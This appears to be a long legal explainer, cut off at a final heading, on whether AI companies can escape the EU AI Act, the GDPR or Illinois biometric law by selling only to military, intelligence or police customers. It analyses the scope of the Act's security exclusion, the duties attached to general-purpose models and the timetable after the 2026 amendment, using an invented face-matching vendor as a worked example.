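# Can AI developers escape regulation by selling only to exempt government customers?

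## What does it mean to be exempt because of who the customer is?

A company that makes face-recognition software might turn away shops, banks and landlords and sell only to a defence ministry, so that a law on AI or personal data no longer applies to it. Whether this can work depends on how the law defines its exemptions. Many laws that bind AI companies exempt military and intelligence work, some also exempt the police, and a few exempt the private contractors that serve these bodies. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, in twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. It notes that exemptions for defence and national security "recur across the sample", but gives no count because security rules were outside the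 study's scope.

### Four kinds of exemption

A customer-based exemption frees a seller from a law because of who the buyer is, regardless of how the buyer uses the product. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restricts how private companies collect fingerprints, face scans and similar data, contains one. Section 25(e), printed in FindLaw's *Illinois Statutes Chapter 740. Civil Liabilities § 14/25. Construction*, exempts any contractor, subcontractor or agent of a state agency or local government "when working for" that body. The clause does not specify what the work must be, so a contractor that scans faces for a county sheriff and one that scans fingerprints for a town's time clocks can both rely on it.

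A purpose-based exemption exempts a product or activity because of what it is for, regardless of who buys it. The EU's 2024 AI Act has one for systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. According to the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble), reproduced in *Article 2 Scope* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, if an army starts using such a system for humanitarian relief, the exemption no longer applies, even though the user is still an army. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, again regardless of the buyer.

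Some laws exempt activities that belong to the state. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, does not apply when state authorities handle data to safeguard national security. The courts read this exemption narrowly, as a case from Austria shows. A parliamentary committee was investigating whether politicians had influenced the country's counter-terrorism office, and the parliament's website published the full name of a witness, an undercover police investigator who had asked for anonymity. The committee was a state body investigating a security service, but this was not enough to exempt it. *A parliamentary committee of inquiry must in principle comply...* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, explains that the inquiry itself would have had to protect national security. The Court said it did not appear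 to do so, but left the final check to the Austrian court.

Other exemptions depend on the type of item. The AI Act largely exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules.

Only a customer-based exemption directly rewards a company for turning buyers away. Under a purpose-based exemption, a short list of military customers is at most evidence that the product has no civilian purpose, and one civilian use by one of those customers can defeat that argument. Where the law exempts the state's own activity, the customer list doesn't help the company unless it can show that it is acting as the state. Limiting who can buy proprietary software also doesn't qualify it for an open-source exemption.

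### Why legislators exempt security work

The reasons for these exemptions are serious, and they are not all the same reason.

In the EU, the most basic reason for exempting national security customers is that the Union can legislate only where its member states have given it authority. Article 4(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* obliges it to respect their "essential State functions" and adds that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". An EU regulation on the software of the French intelligence services would therefore face the objection that the Union had no right to pass it. National parliaments that exempt their own services do so by choice and need other grounds.

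One such ground is that suitable rules may already exist elsewhere. The AI Act's recitals cite public international law as the better framework for AI used in lethal force, and specific national rules as the framework for national security. A procedure designed to test recruitment software would be a poor way to decide whether a targeting system can tell a soldier from a civilian. Police work is a clearer example of this ground. The GDPR excludes it because a companion law, the Law Enforcement Directive, applies instead. The merit of such an exemption depends on the other law existing, which can be hard to establish in the security field. Schwab and colleagues note that states often govern military and intelligence AI through unpublished instruments, so outsiders cannot tell whether any rule exists.

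But secrecy has its own justification. Data protection law gives people a right to ask which data an organisation holds about them. If an intelligence service answered honestly, it would reveal to a suspect that it was watching her. If it answered only the people it was not watching, she could infer the same thing from its silence. AI legislation also requires technical documentation, which can expose a system's weaknesses. For example, a file recording the lighting and camera angles at which a face-matching system fails would help a regulator, but it would be just as useful to someone trying to avoid being recognised.

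Another reason for the exemption is operational need, which the AI Act's recitals also name. If an enemy starts flying a new model of drone and an army's detection software misses it, the army needs a retrained version within days. The assessments and paperwork that civilian product law requires before release take longer than that, and people can die during the delay.

### The state and its supplier

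These reasons all concern what the state does. The private firm that supplies the state is a separate party, and the central question is whether the state's exemption also covers the firm.

Some reasons for exempting the army apply to its suppliers better than others. Secrecy applies fairly well, since a supplier's engineering files describe the same weaknesses as the army's. Operational need does too, because if a firm may not lawfully build a tool, its military customer cannot have it. The argument that other rules already apply is much weaker for the firm. The laws of war bind the army that uses a targeting system but affect the firm that wrote it only indirectly, so a firm exempt from civilian law may not be covered by any other. The treaty also limits EU power by reserving national security to the member states, but making and selling software is ordinary commerce, which the EU routinely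 regulates.

EU institutions have given conflicting answers. In two 2020 rulings, the Court of Justice considered national laws that required telecommunications companies to store customers' data or pass it to security services. According to Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, the result is that what the intelligence services do alone is exempt, while the companies' part stays under EU law even though its purpose is national security. Several governments disliked this, France most of all, and pressed for different wording in later legislation. The AI Act accordingly exempts security work regardless of the type of entity that carries it out, so a private firm can be exempt too. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou welcome the Court's result but find its reasoning weak, partly because security services now rely so heavily on private companies that "purely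 governmental" activity is hard to isolate. They would make the reach of EU law depend on the people whose data is at stake instead of on who handles it.

Regulating a supplier affects its customer, but that does not make the two one party. Rules on vehicle emissions, for example, affect the cars that an intelligence service can buy, and few people would call them interference in intelligence work. A respectable argument for extending the exemption to suppliers is that few states build all their own software, so a legislature could regulate a security service indirectly by regulating the products it buys. Clearview AI, an American face-search company with foreign government clients, relied on this argument in Britain, but the Upper Tribunal rejected it in *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025).

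Extending the exemption to a state body's contractors can leave both the state body and the firm outside the law. *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, by Privacy International, a campaign group that opposed the company in the Clearview case, warns that a firm could escape regulation by serving a state while the state escapes by relying on the firm. The Illinois statute comes close to allowing this. The Act's duties fall on any "private entity", and the definition published by the Illinois General Assembly excludes state and local government agencies. Section 25(e) then exempts their contractors. If a county hires a company to scan faces, the Act, read literally, binds neither of them, although constitutional limits and other statutes may still restrain the county. The Illinois Appellate Court has since narrowed the clause. It held that a government contract alone does not give a company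 blanket immunity, according to *Government Contractors, Take Note*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

### Security or policing, maker or user

Much depends on whether a customer's work counts as national security or as law enforcement. National security means protecting the state's essential functions against serious threats. The Court of Justice, in a definition that Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou quote, describes these threats as activities "capable of seriously destabilising" a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, and gives terrorism as its example. Law enforcement means preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime. EU law regulates it and does not treat it as national security. The treaty article on state functions lists law and order among the functions that the Union must respect, but reserves only national security to the member states.

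A government cannot turn an activity into a matter of national security by relabelling it. The Upper Tribunal's summary of the European case law includes a Latvian dispute over publishing drivers' penalty points. The Court of Justice held there that road safety is a public task but not a matter of national security. The Upper Tribunal also records the Court's view that an authority whose main business is national security remains under the GDPR for whatever else it does. Some activities are harder to classify. The Court requires a threat to national security to be genuine and present, or at least foreseeable, and distinguishes it from the general and permanent risk of unrest or serious crime. But terrorism is both a crime and a threat to the state, and intelligence services and police forces investigate it together, so a face search in a joint terrorism case might or might not count as national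 security.

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. If a software company sells a face-matching program to a police force, the company is the provider and the police force is the deployer. The provider's duties mostly arise from placing a system or model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether paid or free.

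Data protection law uses a different pair of roles: the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A provider may be either or neither. If it delivers its program on a disk and never sees a customer's photographs, it is neither controller nor processor for the searches that the customer runs. If it hosts the photographs on its own servers and follows the customer's instructions, it is normally a processor. If it gathers millions of faces on its own initiative and sells access to them, it is a controller, and its duties do not depend on who is searching. The AI Act leaves all these duties in place, so a company exempt from the Act may still be fully subject to data protection law.

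### The example vendor

An invented company, the example vendor, illustrates these differences. Its only product is a face-matching system. A user submits a photograph, and the software turns the face into a string of numbers, compares them with the numbers for stored faces, and returns the closest matches. At stage 1 the vendor sells the system to a defence ministry and refuses all other customers. At stage 2 it also sells to a police force. At stage 3 it adds a private security firm that wants to spot known shoplifters at the doors of shopping centres.

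The same software is dual-use in every case, meaning it suits both civilian and military or security purposes. No one can tell from the code whether the face on the screen belongs to an enemy officer or to a teenager who once shoplifted.

If a law exempts anyone who works for a government body, the vendor is exempt at stages 1 and 2. At stage 3, the law applies to its sale to the security firm, and the law's wording determines whether the vendor also loses its exemption for the other two customers. If the law exempts only national security purposes, the vendor is exempt at stage 1 as long as the ministry keeps to those purposes, but it loses the exemption with its first sale for ordinary police work. If the law exempts only the state's own security activity, the ministry is exempt at stage 1, but the vendor, as an independent business, is not exempt at any stage. If the exemption depends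 on the type of item, the vendor is exempt for all three customers or for none.

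## Does the EU AI Act exempt a company that sells only to armed forces and intelligence services?

The AI Act can exempt such a company, but the exemption depends on what its products are used for, not on who buys them. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells only to armies will often qualify, because armies buy software for finding targets and sorting intercepted messages. But armies also buy software for hiring clerks and managing hospitals, and the Act still covers those products.

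A supplier that qualifies escapes the whole Act, including the prohibitions in Article 5. These have applied since February 2025 and, among other things, forbid filling a face-recognition database with pictures scraped indiscriminately from the internet. The duties on high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools and many biometric ones, will apply later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. There has been little enforcement so far. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that a year after the prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any action under them. The reach of Article 2(3) must therefore be judged from its wording and from the European Commission's guidance, which does not bind the courts.

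### The wording of Article 2(3)

The article, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, has three parts. The first leaves member states' powers over national security unaffected, whatever kind of body a state entrusts with that work. The second, on which a supplier would rely, exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" they are sold or used "exclusively" for the excluded purposes. The third deals with systems that stay outside the EU but produce output for use inside it.

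The words "where and in so far" mean that the exclusion applies separately to each activity the Act regulates. These are placing a system on the market, putting it into service (supplying it to a deployer for first use, or starting to use one's own) and using it afterwards. Each activity has its own purpose, so the Act can cover one and not another. If a company sells a translation system to businesses and an intelligence agency buys a copy to read intercepted letters, the Act covers the company's sale but not the agency's use.

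The Act's military exemption applies to systems used "with or without modification", so a product need not be purpose-built for the military to qualify. An air force may use a commercial image classifier as it came or retrain it on pictures of enemy aircraft, and the exemption covers both uses. The phrase is less clear for sellers. In *Beyond the Scope?*, a master's thesis in law, Laag asks how much a developer can change a system before it becomes a new one. If a contractor rebuilds a civilian product for an army and the rebuilt version counts as a separate system, the contractor can sell that version under the exemption for a purely military purpose, even if the original has civilian buyers.

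"Exclusively" is the hardest condition to meet. A company that sells its system for even one civilian purpose falls under the Act. Laag thinks it is debatable whether a merely incidental civilian use would have the same effect. Vogiatzoglou (2024) points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that the Court of Justice has long insisted on a narrow reading of any departure from EU law on security grounds, so a court would probably be strict.

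The last phrase, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", allows private firms to benefit from the exclusion. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, give the example of a private operator that an intelligence agency hires to run live face recognition for gathering intelligence. The Act does not apply to that use, although it severely restricts police use of the same technology. The phrase also means that an army is not exempt simply because it is an army. The Commission concludes that the exclusion depends on the system's purpose or use, not on who uses it.

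Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and its only customer is an army. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This company's documents describe ranking applicants, which is an employment purpose. The Act lists employment as a high-risk area, so the company must comply. Payroll software for the same army also has a non-military purpose, but its provider would probably have few obligations, because the Act leaves minimal-risk systems almost unregulated.

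The army might argue that recruitment is itself a defence purpose because a force without soldiers cannot defend anything, but that reasoning would make everything an army does a defence purpose. The buyer's identity would then settle every case, a result the Act's wording avoids. The recital's reasons for the exclusion, chiefly the laws of war and the operational needs of security work, also have no bearing on whether a program ranks women fairly for a clerk's post. A system that picks pilots for a particular combat mission would be much harder to classify. The Act does not define military or defence purposes, and the treaties are little help. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-society group in The Hague, reviewed the treaty provisions on defence policy in 2022. According to its *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, they refer to military "means", "assets"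 and "implications", but never to military purposes.

The last part of the article covers remote services. The Act normally applies to foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU, so that nobody can avoid it by moving servers abroad, but it makes an exception where the output serves only security purposes. A Canadian company that analyses satellite pictures on its own machines and sends the results to the Dutch armed forces is therefore outside the Act. Laag reads this part of the article as extending EU jurisdiction over such output, but the part begins with the words "This Regulation does not apply".

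### When the purpose changes or was mixed from the start

Recital 24 explains how the Act treats a system that moves between military and civilian use. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, and a recital cannot override the articles, but the Commission's guidelines follow Recital 24 closely on this point.

| The company sold the system for | The customer uses it for | Seller's position | User's position |
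|---|---|---|---|
| Defence or national security only | The same | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| Defence or national security only | Civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily | The recital adds no duty | Must make sure the system complies |
| Security and civilian purposes together | Defence or national security | Must comply as provider | Outside the Act for that use |
| Civilian or police purposes only | Defence or national security | Must comply as provider | Outside the Act for that use |

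When an army uses a battlefield system for flood relief, the army has to bring it into compliance. The European Commission adds that if the army believes the system already complies, it must verify this before that use begins. Compliance is hard to achieve at this stage because developers do much of the work the Act requires for a high-risk system, such as risk management and control of the training data, while designing the product. A developer that sold its system as exempt had no reason to do that work, and the recital does not oblige it to help later. The army may also become the provider in law, because under Article 25 a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties.

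This arrangement favors the seller, which can declare a military purpose and leave the customer responsible if it uses the system for something else. ECNL's example of the danger is Pegasus, the phone spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group. Pegasus was nominally a national security product, but clients allegedly used it for law enforcement as well, and abused it there too. However, a company that knows at the time of sale that its customer will also use the system for civilian work, and sells it for that work, is selling it for a mixed purpose, even if its marketing mentions only military use.

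A company that sells a system for both exempt and non-exempt uses must comply with the Act from the start. The Commission gives the example of a company that offers one face-recognition system for both law enforcement and national security. That company is the provider of a dual-use system and must meet the Act's requirements, even though its intelligence customers may still use the product without being subject to the Act. Laag summarizes this as requiring the design to comply, but not the security agency's use.

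A company probably cannot keep later civilian sales outside the Act by selling to an exempt customer first. Suppose it sells software for reading satellite images to a defence ministry in January and to an insurer in June. Placing on the market means only the first supply in the EU, so the company might argue that it placed the system on the market in January, for an exempt purpose, and that the June sale was not a new placing. But supplying the software to the insurer for the insurer's first use looks like putting it into service, and the purpose in June is civilian. The recital also brings within the Act any system that a company supplies for both exempt and civilian purposes, regardless of which sale came first.

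Vogiatzoglou concludes that a developer serving both civilian and exempt customers will need at least two systems, one that complies with the Act and one that does not, and doubts that the exempt one would be profitable. A cheaper method is to build one system and lock the restricted functions for civilian buyers. Laag distrusts this method because a customer or a hacker may remove the lock. Laag prefers either a separate system or add-ons sold separately from the main product.

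Even an honest developer may not know in advance which category its product belongs to. Vogiatzoglou objects that nobody can apply the Court of Justice's test for a national security threat when putting a product on the market, because a threat may become a matter of ordinary public security after the sale. ECNL likewise argues that developers will not build one system for investigating a drug gang and another for a bomb threat.

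### How the exclusion grew

The exclusion in the Commission's original proposal was much narrower. It covered only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", and the recital tied this to the EU's common foreign and security policy. The Slovenian Presidency of the Council, the body in which national governments negotiate EU laws, then added national security. The final version added defence and the phrases about modification and the type of entity. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) describes the result as clearly aligned with the Council, which wanted to protect member states' powers over internal security and the Union's strategic autonomy. Vogiatzoglou traces the exclusion to an almost identical one that governments had sought in 2021 for a regulation on the privacy of electronic communications.

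While the Act was still in draft, ECNL asked whether it would cover drone-guidance software that a start-up builds with its own money, without an order from any ministry, but intends to offer only to defence ministries. The answer was unclear because the draft recital justified the exclusion by the defence policies of the member states and the Union, and it is hard to see how regulating a product interferes with anybody's defence policy before a state has asked for that product.

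The final text settles most of this in the start-up's favour. It no longer refers to development and excludes systems that a company places on the market exclusively for military purposes. Offering a system to defence ministries fits that description even without a prior contract. A separate provision exempts research, testing and development before the first sale, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some doubt remains because the Commission's guidelines mention private operators "entrusted by the Member States" with security tasks. If being entrusted were a condition of the exclusion, the Act would apply to the start-up until a ministry hired it. But the phrase comes from the opening part of Article 2(3), on national powers, and the part on AI systems contains no such condition.

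Whether the state has entrusted a firm with the task should matter more when the firm claims to protect national security on its own initiative. An energy company that scans faces at the gates of its power stations without a request from the state would struggle to show that it is doing more than guarding its property.

ECNL argued that nobody can identify in advance a technology that will serve only national security. It proposed narrower wording for the exemption, which the legislators did not adopt.

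### The conflict with the Court of Justice

The AI Act's exemption expressly covers private entities, a departure from the Court of Justice's rulings of 6 October 2020 on telecommunications data, *Privacy International* (C-623/17) and *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18). Governments had relied on the treaty provision that reserves national security to the member states. The Court answered, in a passage that the European Commission quotes, that a national security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable". Vogiatzoglou reads paragraphs 102 to 104 of *La Quadrature du Net* as limiting the national security exemption to purely governmental action. On this reading, EU law governs any measure by which a state imposes obligations on private companies in a field that EU law touches.

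Vogiatzoglou argues from this that Article 2(3) contradicts the case law. The Court's rulings form part of EU primary law, which ranks with the treaties and above any regulation. They therefore override a regulation that exempts private parties where the Court has held that EU law applies, and a future judgment may narrow the exclusion. Vogiatzoglou rightly qualifies the claim with the word "arguably".

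Both rulings concerned telecommunications companies that acted under state orders and held the data because of their ordinary business. A firm that sells targeting software to an army is not under such an order, and the people whose movements the army analyses were never the firm's customers. The Court did not have to decide whether a voluntary sale for a security purpose counts as governmental action, and its reasoning does not easily apply to one.

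The EU's power to regulate an activity does not oblige it to do so. The Court rejected the claim that the treaty put the companies' activities beyond the EU's reach, but it was deciding how far an existing directive protecting the confidentiality of communications extended. In the AI Act, the legislators set the limit themselves and chose not to regulate as far as the treaty allows. They also excluded private individuals who use AI at home, and nobody thinks the treaties forbade that. To strike down the security exclusion, the Court would have to find that the EU is obliged to regulate suppliers of security AI, perhaps under the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and neither ruling went that far.

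Vogiatzoglou's argument about personal data is stronger. If a state orders a phone company to run an AI system over its customers' messages to look for terrorists, Article 2(3) exempts the system from the AI Act even though a private company operates it. But the company's handling of the messages remains subject to EU law under the 2020 rulings, because the AI Act leaves data protection law unchanged. Vogiatzoglou would apply that law whenever a private firm or a police force first collected the data. This makes the exemption much less valuable to a supplier that hosts personal data, but hardly affects one that only delivers software.

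Later rulings bear on the point only indirectly. In a 2023 case against Poland, the Court held that organising the courts is not a matter of national security. A regulator could cite this ruling, along with the Latvian and Austrian judgments, against a company that labels an ordinary product as security-related, but none of the three concerned a private seller or interpreted Article 2(3). When Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024, no case on the exclusion had reached the Court. Until one does, the Commission and national authorities decide how strictly to apply it, and Vogiatzoglou expects this to vary by country.

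### General-purpose AI models

The exclusion refers only to AI systems, which creates an additional problem for developers of large language models. The Act distinguishes a system, such as a finished chatbot, from the model inside it, and puts the duties for general-purpose models in a separate chapter, Chapter V. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A company that had trained its model on an intelligence service's files would be very reluctant to publish such a summary. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes a systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate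 the model for dangers, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing these duties with fines.

The Act's text suggests that a company selling only to armed forces and intelligence services is still bound. Article 2's exemptions for scientific research and pre-market development cover "AI systems or AI models", but its security exclusion omits "models". A court would ordinarily assume that the legislators intended the difference. The Commission's FAQ describes exemptions for open-source models but none for defence customers.

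There are also good arguments for exempting the model. The opening part of Article 2(3) protects national security powers from the whole Act, including Chapter V. It would also be strange to exempt an intelligence service's system because of its secrecy and then require documentation of the model that contains most of the secrets. Read literally, however, Recital 97 would regulate a model even inside an exempt system. It treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and supplies that system or puts it into service, and it applies the model duties "in addition to those for AI systems". But the words "in addition" presuppose that the system has duties of its own, so the recital was probably not written with exempt systems in mind. On balance, the wording favours regulation, although the purpose of the exclusion favours exemption, so a developer that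 relied on the exemption would be taking a serious legal risk.

A company probably can't stay outside Chapter V just by supplying its model to a single ministry. The chapter applies only once a provider places a model on the market, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that this rule survived the July 2026 amendments. But the definition of placing on the market sets no minimum number of customers. Freshfields, a law firm, lists the Commission's examples, which include copying the model onto a customer's own infrastructure. A ministry with classified networks would receive the model that way.

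A company has the strongest argument that the Act doesn't cover it when a ministry orders a model for its own use. The model was never offered to anyone else, so it is hard to say it was placed on a "market". The Act's definition of a provider also includes a body that has a model developed and places it on the market under its own name. If the ministry commissions the model, owns it and never passes it on, it looks more like the developer than the contractor does, and arguably nobody has placed anything on the market. This argument would not help a company that trained a model for its own purposes and sold the ministry a copy.

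A company could go further by keeping the model on its own servers, using it to write intelligence reports, and selling only the reports to a few agencies. Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments on models that never leave their developers in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the research organisation Apollo Research. Developers commonly keep models internal at least for a time. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it.

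The argument that the Act does not apply rests mostly on its wording. The Act covers a developer's own use of an AI system, because that counts as "putting into service", but for models it mentions only "placing on the market". Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company that never markets its model can therefore argue that its duties never begin.

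The Commission takes a broader view. In its FAQ, it treats a model as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The company that sells intelligence reports meets the first condition, and may meet the second if the reports are about people in Europe. This reading draws on another sentence of Recital 97, which exempts models used only internally if neither condition holds. However, a model that fails to qualify for that exemption does not necessarily meet the definition of being placed on the market. The Commission says its guidelines on models are not binding, but it will base its enforcement on them.

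Pistillo considers reading "market" broadly enough to cover in-house use, but notes that this would leave almost no difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Pistillo finds Recital 97's rule on integration more persuasive. A model can do little until its developer connects it to tools, data and computers, and at that point it becomes part of a system. If the developer puts that system into service, even for its own use, the model inside counts as placed on the market. Pistillo adds that any other result would be perverse, because the Act would govern in-house systems built on weak models while leaving the strongest models unregulated. But an in-house system used exclusively for national security is exempt, and it remains unsettled whether an exempt system can contain a regulated model.

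Many defence contractors will never face these problems, because they adapt another company's model. The Commission regards a company that fine-tunes a model as the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A contractor that adapts a commercial language model for an army will rarely come near that figure. The contractor's finished system is exempt if its purpose is exclusively military, and the company that put the underlying model on the civilian market remains responsible for the duties attached to that model.

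### The example vendor

At stage 1 the AI Act does not apply to the vendor, as long as it offers the face-matching system only for defence purposes. If the ministry later uses the system to record when its office staff arrive, the ministry must bring it into compliance. At stage 2 the sale to the police gives the system a mixed purpose, so the vendor must comply as its provider, but the ministry's military use remains exempt. At stage 3 the vendor must still comply, and the security firm also has duties as a deployer. Chapter V covers general-purpose models, so it does not apply at any stage to a system that only matches faces.

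## Does selling to police or to foreign governments take a company outside the AI Act?

Selling to a police force in the EU does not take a company outside the AI Act. Selling only to governments outside the EU usually does, because the Act regulates what companies supply or use in the EU and has no rule on exports. This has little to do with the buyer being a government, since a European company that sold the same software only to supermarkets in Brazil would also be outside the Act.

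### Police customers

The Act defines law enforcement broadly. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, the definition includes guarding against threats to public security and work that others do on behalf of a police authority. A private company that runs face searches for a police force is therefore engaged in law enforcement, and the restrictions on police use apply to its searches.

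Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, has entries for biometrics, law enforcement and migration, and most AI systems that seriously affect people in police work fall under one of them. The biometrics entry includes remote biometric identification, which means recognising people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, train it on suitable data and document how it works. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements.

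A provider can escape these duties if a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment. The provider decides this itself, but must document its reasons and register the system. A face-matching company would have a weak case for this exception, even if its software only lists candidates for a detective to check. The exception requires that the system not materially influence the decision, and the list determines whom the detective looks at. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

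The prohibitions in Article 5 also apply to companies that supply the police. The ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping has no police exception, and it covers selling a tool for that purpose as well as using one. But the ban applies to systems that "create or expand" such databases, so a company could argue that it does not cover a tool that only searches a database someone else has already built. That argument would fail if the tool also added newly scraped pictures.

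Other prohibitions leave more room for police work. The ban on predicting crime applies only when the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits, and it allows tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts. The ban on using people's biometric data to sort them by race, religion or similar traits has an exception for categorising such data in law enforcement. The ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and schools. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objects that police and migration authorities can still use emotion recognition. These limits benefit sellers as well as the police, because a company may sell a product for a use that the Act permits.

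### Lighter rules for police work

The exceptions for real-time face recognition relieve only the police who use it, not the company that sells it. The Act bans police from using it in publicly accessible places except for three purposes: searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and finding suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing such use. Police must then get approval for each deployment from a judge or an independent authority in advance, though in an emergency they can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

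This particular ban does not apply to the seller, because it forbids "the use" of real-time recognition and does not mention supply. But the product is still high-risk, so the seller has all the duties that come with that classification, and its sales depend on how many member states pass the necessary laws.

Searching recorded footage is less restricted. Police looking for a particular suspect must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, a requirement that the Council of the EU (2024) lists among the additional obligations on law enforcement. They need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Comparing a still from a robbery with a file of police photographs seems to fit that description, and it is probably the most common reason for buying a face-matching system. This exception too is for the police,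 so it makes the product easier to use but removes none of the seller's duties.

Article 46, on emergencies, can help the seller directly. It lets a national authority allow a company to sell a specific high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security or to protect life. The permission is temporary and covers only that country, and the assessment must continue in the meantime. The authority must first conclude that the system already meets the Act's substantive requirements, so a company that has done no work on risk or training data would not qualify. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have the permission withdrawn.

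In urgent cases, the police may start using a system before they have this permission, as long as they request it during or soon after the use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. This second concession applies to law enforcement and civil protection authorities, and the text does not mention their suppliers. A court would probably not punish a company for supplying a system that the police could lawfully use, but a company could hardly base its sales on emergencies.

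The Act also relaxes several duties to inform people. Some apply to the provider and some to the deployer, so the benefit varies.

| Duty | Who owes it | Rule in police work |
|---|---|---|
| Design a system so that people know they are dealing with AI | Provider | Does not apply to systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report crime |
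| Mark synthetic text, sound and images as artificial | Provider | Does not apply where the law authorises the system for such work |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or categorising them | Deployer | Does not apply where the law permits the system for such work, with safeguards |
| Disclose that an image, recording or video is a deep fake | Deployer | Does not apply where the law authorises the use |
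| Tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them | Deployer | The Law Enforcement Directive's rule on information applies instead |

The exemptions in the first two rows help a company that sells police a chatbot for undercover work or a generator of fake images, but not one that sells face-matching software, which doesn't talk to people or produce pictures of them.

The confidentiality of police work can make a seller's position harder. A provider must monitor how its high-risk system performs after the sale, and deployers must normally report serious incidents to the provider. Police can leave sensitive operational data out of those reports, so the company may learn that its software contributed to a wrongful arrest without learning how. Police systems are also registered in a non-public part of the EU database. Computer Weekly reports criticism that police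 and migration authorities will not have to reveal whether they use risky AI, although they must still register it with regulators.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

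The postponement covers the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the duties of providers and deployers, including deployers' 48-hour rule for searches of recorded footage. The older prohibitions, including those on scraping and real-time recognition, remain in force.

Two new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The second ban does not prevent the sale or use of a system where national law gives the authorities a defence for handling such material, for example in a criminal investigation. This is one of the few police exceptions that expressly extend to the seller.

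Under the transition rules in Article 111, if a company puts a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply to it only once the company significantly changes the system's design. According to the amendment's recitals, a company that has lawfully supplied one unit before the deadline may keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. EDRi objects that this rewards companies for selling early. The Act's prohibitions apply regardless of when a system was put on the market.

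Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities get a shorter reprieve and must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. A company that sells its first copy to a police force in November 2027 therefore gains less than three years, whereas one that sells only to private security firms could in principle sell an unchanged system indefinitely without complying.

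In practice, few software companies could use either period in full. Face-matching systems need retraining as cameras and photographs change, and a thorough retraining might count as a significant change of design. The Act does not define that phrase.

A company might also hope to qualify for the transition period by making its first sale to an exempt customer. Suppose it sells a system to a defence ministry in 2027, solely for defence, and offers the same system to a security firm in 2028. Under the recital, the relevant date is when the company first supplied a unit of that "high-risk AI system" on the Union market. But the Act did not apply to the defence sale, so it is doubtful that the system was legally high-risk at the time. Neither the article nor the recital covers this case. One ordinary civilian sale before the deadline would give the company the same benefit with much less doubt.

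The amendment changed Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, but not in ways that affect this question. It rewrote paragraph 2, on certain regulated products, and updated the references to data protection law in paragraph 7. A new paragraph 13 lets the Commission limit duties that duplicate those in other product laws. The amendment left unchanged the security exclusion in Article 2(3), the foreign police exemption in Article 2(4) and the list of companies the Act covers.

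### Foreign police who cooperate with Europe

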